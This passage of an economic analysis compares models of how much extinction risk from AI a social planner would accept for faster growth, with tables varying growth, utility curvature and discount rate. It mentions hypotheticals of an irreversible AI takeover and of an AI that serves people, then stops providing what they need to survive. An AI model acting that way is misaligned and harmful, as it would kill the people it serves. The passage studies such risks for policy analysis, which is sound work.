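Jones's simpler model spreads the danger over the years people use AI. The planner keeps using AI until the value of a year of life (v) equals the growth rate divided by the yearly hazard. With v = 6 and a hazard of 1% a year, growth below 6% therefore never justifies using AI.

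Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, after which consumption stays constant. The rule would be the same if they arrived year by year, because each year of use brings its own growth and danger. But the result also depends on what happens when people are not using AI. In the standard case, consumption then grows by 2% a year. The next table gives new calculations, for both versions, of the best period of use and the total extinction risk when the hazard is 1% a year.

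| Growth with AI | No other growth, γ = 1 | No other growth, γ = 2 | 2% growth without AI, γ = 1 | 2% growth without AI, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| 8% | 25 years, 22% | 3.1 years, 3.1% | Never | Never |
| 10% | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4.4% | 10 years, 10% | Never |
| 20% | 70 years, 50% | 5.5 years, 5.3% | 55 years, 42% | 1.5 years, 1.5% |
| 30% | 80 years, 55% | 5.0 years, 4.8% | 70 years, 50% | 2.4 years, 2.4% |

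If the economy would grow at its ordinary rate without AI, the minimum growth rate that justifies any use of AI rises from 6% to 9% with log utility, and to 15% with γ = 2, because AI adds less and extinction destroys a richer future. Jones's result that a planner with γ = 2 would use AI for four and a half years at 10% growth therefore depends on the assumption that the economy would stagnate without it.

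In his version with γ = 2, the total risk the planner accepts peaks at 5.4% when growth is 17%, then falls to 5.3% at 20% growth and 4.8% at 30%. At 30% growth, the planner stops about six months sooner than at 20%, but consumption has risen 4.4-fold by then instead of threefold. Above 17%, faster growth lets people become richer while taking less risk, so a lower accepted risk does not mean that the planner is more cautious.

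Poorer people would accept the same danger in return for slower growth. If γ = 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone with half the average consumption, so any growth above 2.5% would justify some use of AI in Jones's version. Someone with twice the average consumption would need growth above 13%.

Jones describes his hazards of 1% and 2% a year as made up. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project proposes, as an example, limiting the hazard from each company to 1% a month. A single company at that limit would create a hazard of about 12% a year, and Jones's rule would then require growth above 72%.

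If the danger comes from progress itself, the growth rate doesn't change how much total risk is acceptable. Gan separates state hazard, the danger of having a system in use, from step hazard, the danger of developing a more capable one. State hazard adds up over time, while step hazard depends only on how far the technology advances. If all the danger were step hazard and consumption rose in line with AI's capabilities, tripling growth would also triple the yearly hazard. In Jones's version with log utility, 30% growth with a 3% hazard would justify the same one-in-three risk as 10% growth with a 1% hazard, but people would take that risk over 13 years instead of 40.

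### Learning how dangerous AI is

These calculations assume that the planner knows the hazard. Suppose instead that a planner with log utility considers hazards of 1% and 2% equally likely, and that AI brings 10% growth. In Jones's version, a planner who knew the hazard would use AI for 40 years if it were 1% and never if it were 2%. A planner who had to decide without knowing would use AI for about seven and a half years. Learning the hazard first makes the expected gain from AI about ten times as large, which would justify waiting more than a century for the answer at a 2% discount rate.

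Waiting may not reveal the danger, because people also learn about a technology by using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both learning by waiting and learning by use. In the model, waiting delays the gains, while expanding the technology reveals more about its dangers but cannot be undone. A regulator does not know what the company expanding the technology has learned, and the company may care too little about harm to others.

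They find that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the company can expand the technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and adjusts it as evidence arrives. A company that expands more slowly than the cap allows doesn't worsen the worst-case result, because it can still avoid an expansion that later proves dangerous. The result supports gradual expansion, but the right speed depends on what the regulator believes about the gains and dangers.

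### Certain extinction at a later date

Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that brings fast growth for a known number of years and then kills everyone. For example, it might serve people well until it discovers a technology that lets it stop providing something they need to survive. This table gives the earliest extinction date, in years after AI takes over, that would leave the planner as well off as without AI, assuming a 3% discount rate.

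| Yearly growth with AI | θ = 0.7 | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62 | 92 | 228 | 404 |
| 10% | 40 | 68 | 210 | 389 |
| 20% | 26 | 50 | 200 | 382 |
| 30% | 20 | 42 | 196 | 379 |

Raising growth from 5% to 30% brings the earliest acceptable date forward by half a century with log utility, but changes the date by only 14% with θ = 1.5.

The 196-year figure is equivalent to the 0.28% cutoff for immediate extinction. At a 3% discount rate, everything after year 196 carries 0.28% of the weight of the whole future. With θ = 1.5, utility is almost constant once people are near its ceiling, so losing all those later years is about as bad for the planner as a 0.28% chance of losing everything today.

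The long wait, like the low cutoff, therefore results from the very high value of a year of life in Growiec and Prettner's calculations. Lowering that value from about 430 years of consumption to Jones's 6 years would shorten the wait from 196 years to about 63. In the standard case with 10% growth, the earliest acceptable date is 152 years from now with γ = 2 and 77 years from now with log utility.

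With θ = 1.5, 30% growth and almost no immediate risk, Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts up to a 1.2% chance that everyone will die after 50 years. That is over four times the highest chance of immediate extinction it would accept, because discounting gives a later loss less weight.

With log utility, the planner prefers a world with AI and certain extinction after 50 years to a world without AI. Few people would endorse that choice, since many of today's children would still be alive then. Yet the same planner would give up 92% of consumption every year to make AI safe if it would otherwise cause certain extinction after 100 years.

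### Why patience can work in both directions

The next table shows how the discount rate affects Growiec and Prettner's results for log utility and 30% growth.

| Discount rate | Largest acceptable immediate risk | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 30 years |
| 3% | 45% | 42 years |
| 1% | 69% | 85 years |
| 0.2% | 88% | 267 years |

A more patient planner accepts a larger immediate risk, because the survivors' advantage from AI keeps growing. But if extinction is certain at some later date in the AI world, a more patient planner requires that date to be further away, because they give more weight to the years after it, when AI brings no benefits. A planner who doesn't discount the future would find even extinction millions of years from now unacceptable.

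The contrast is greatest when θ = 0.7. At a 1% discount rate and 30% growth, the planner would accept any immediate risk below 100%, but would refuse AI that was certain to kill everyone after 35 years.

With θ = 1.5, the ceiling on utility makes a more patient planner tolerate less risk under both timings. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% moves the earliest acceptable extinction date from 196 years to 3,567.

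### Danger that rises with output

Growth could itself create danger if an AI ignored side effects such as pollution. Growiec and Prettner represent this with an extinction hazard proportional to the logarithm of consumption, measured in multiples of subsistence. At a constant growth rate, the yearly hazard rises by the same amount every year, so extinction is eventually certain, and faster growth brings it forward. In the simplest case, where consumption starts at subsistence, quadrupling the growth rate halves humanity's expected lifespan.

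With log utility, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, their results imply that the planner would accept a hazard of about 0.9% a year at the start, rising to 2.2% after 50 years. Humanity would survive for about 52 years on average.

For θ = 1.5, some very small hazard of this kind must be acceptable, because AI without danger is better than no AI. They conclude that the planner would never accept one, though a note to their table allows for a hazard too small for their method to detect. A new calculation from their formula puts the acceptable hazard at about 0.004% a year at first, rising to 0.01% after 50 years. Their method also finds no acceptable hazard for log utility with 5% growth, where the correct starting figure is about 0.2% a year.

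Growiec and Prettner also model a hazard that rises with consumption towards an upper limit. With their inputs, it starts at about 90% of that limit, so it is almost constant. At a 3% discount rate, raising growth from 5% to 30% increases the highest acceptable limit from 0.3% to 1.7% a year with log utility, but only from 0.004% to 0.009% with θ = 1.5.

A constant hazard can also replace the one-time risk in the standard case. If AI creates the same danger every year forever, these are the highest hazards the planner would accept.

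| Yearly growth with AI | γ = 2 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10% a year | 0.75% a year |
| 30% | 0.13% a year | 1.9% a year |

A planner with γ = 2 and 30% growth would therefore refuse a permanent hazard of 1% a year, but would accept it for 2.4 years if they could then stop. The planner in Jones's model can always stop, while Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible. Jones's rule applies only if switching off the system also ends the danger.

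### Slow growth also carries risk

All these comparisons treat the world without AI as safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that people already have dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons. If each level of technology carries a certain hazard per year, total risk depends on how long people remain at each level:

total hazard = sum over technology levels of (yearly hazard × years spent at that level)

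Suppose the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year until technology has improved tenfold, and then disappears. At 2% growth, the tenfold improvement takes 115 years, and the total risk over that time is 11%. At 10% growth, it takes 23 years, and the total risk is 2.3%. If technology stopped improving, the danger would never end, and extinction would eventually be certain.

The argument works only if there is reason to expect later technology to be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that richer people will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. The yearly hazard then rises and later falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve. In their model, humanity can survive indefinitely only if the curvature γ is above 1. With lower curvature, people keep valuing extra consumption so much that they never make the world safe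 enough.

In the simulation with γ = 1.5, the hazard is 0.1% a year today, rises for about another 25 years and then falls. Humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. An immediate ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. If AI provided this leap but carried an immediate extinction risk above 1.1%, it would lower humanity's chance of survival. The simulation therefore supports speeding up ordinary progress more clearly than it supports taking a large risk with AI.

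Faster growth does not always bring safety sooner. Technology may become dangerous earlier while laws and international agreements improve at their own pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures follow a fixed schedule and faster technological progress turns a survivable future into certain extinction. According to an online *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model assumed that consumption causes the danger, but new technology is the more plausible cause. If so, limiting consumption might not make people safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their revised model, in which the danger depends on technology, withstands this criticism.

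If the danger comes from developing each new technology, running the same experiments sooner leaves total risk unchanged, or can raise it if simultaneous experiments are more dangerous than consecutive ones. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), there may then be a growth rate that minimises total risk, and it is above zero as long as existing technology carries any danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that this rate may be high. Below it, faster growth would both raise consumption and lower total risk.

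Adding a background hazard to the standard case barely changes the cutoff for AI unless AI affects that hazard. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year, γ is 2 and AI brings 10% growth. If AI leaves the hazard unchanged, the cutoff is 5.0%, almost the same as without the hazard. If the growth ends the hazard after 20 years, the cutoff rises to 8.1%.

Growiec and Prettner expect the background danger to be much smaller than the danger from AI. They put humanity's expected lifespan at hundreds of thousands of years or more with natural risks alone, and perhaps a tenth or a hundredth of that with nuclear and biological weapons included. AI without guaranteed safety could reduce it to decades. If the background danger were 0.01% a year, which corresponds to an expected lifespan of 10,000 years, ending it after 20 years would raise the cutoff only to 5.2%.
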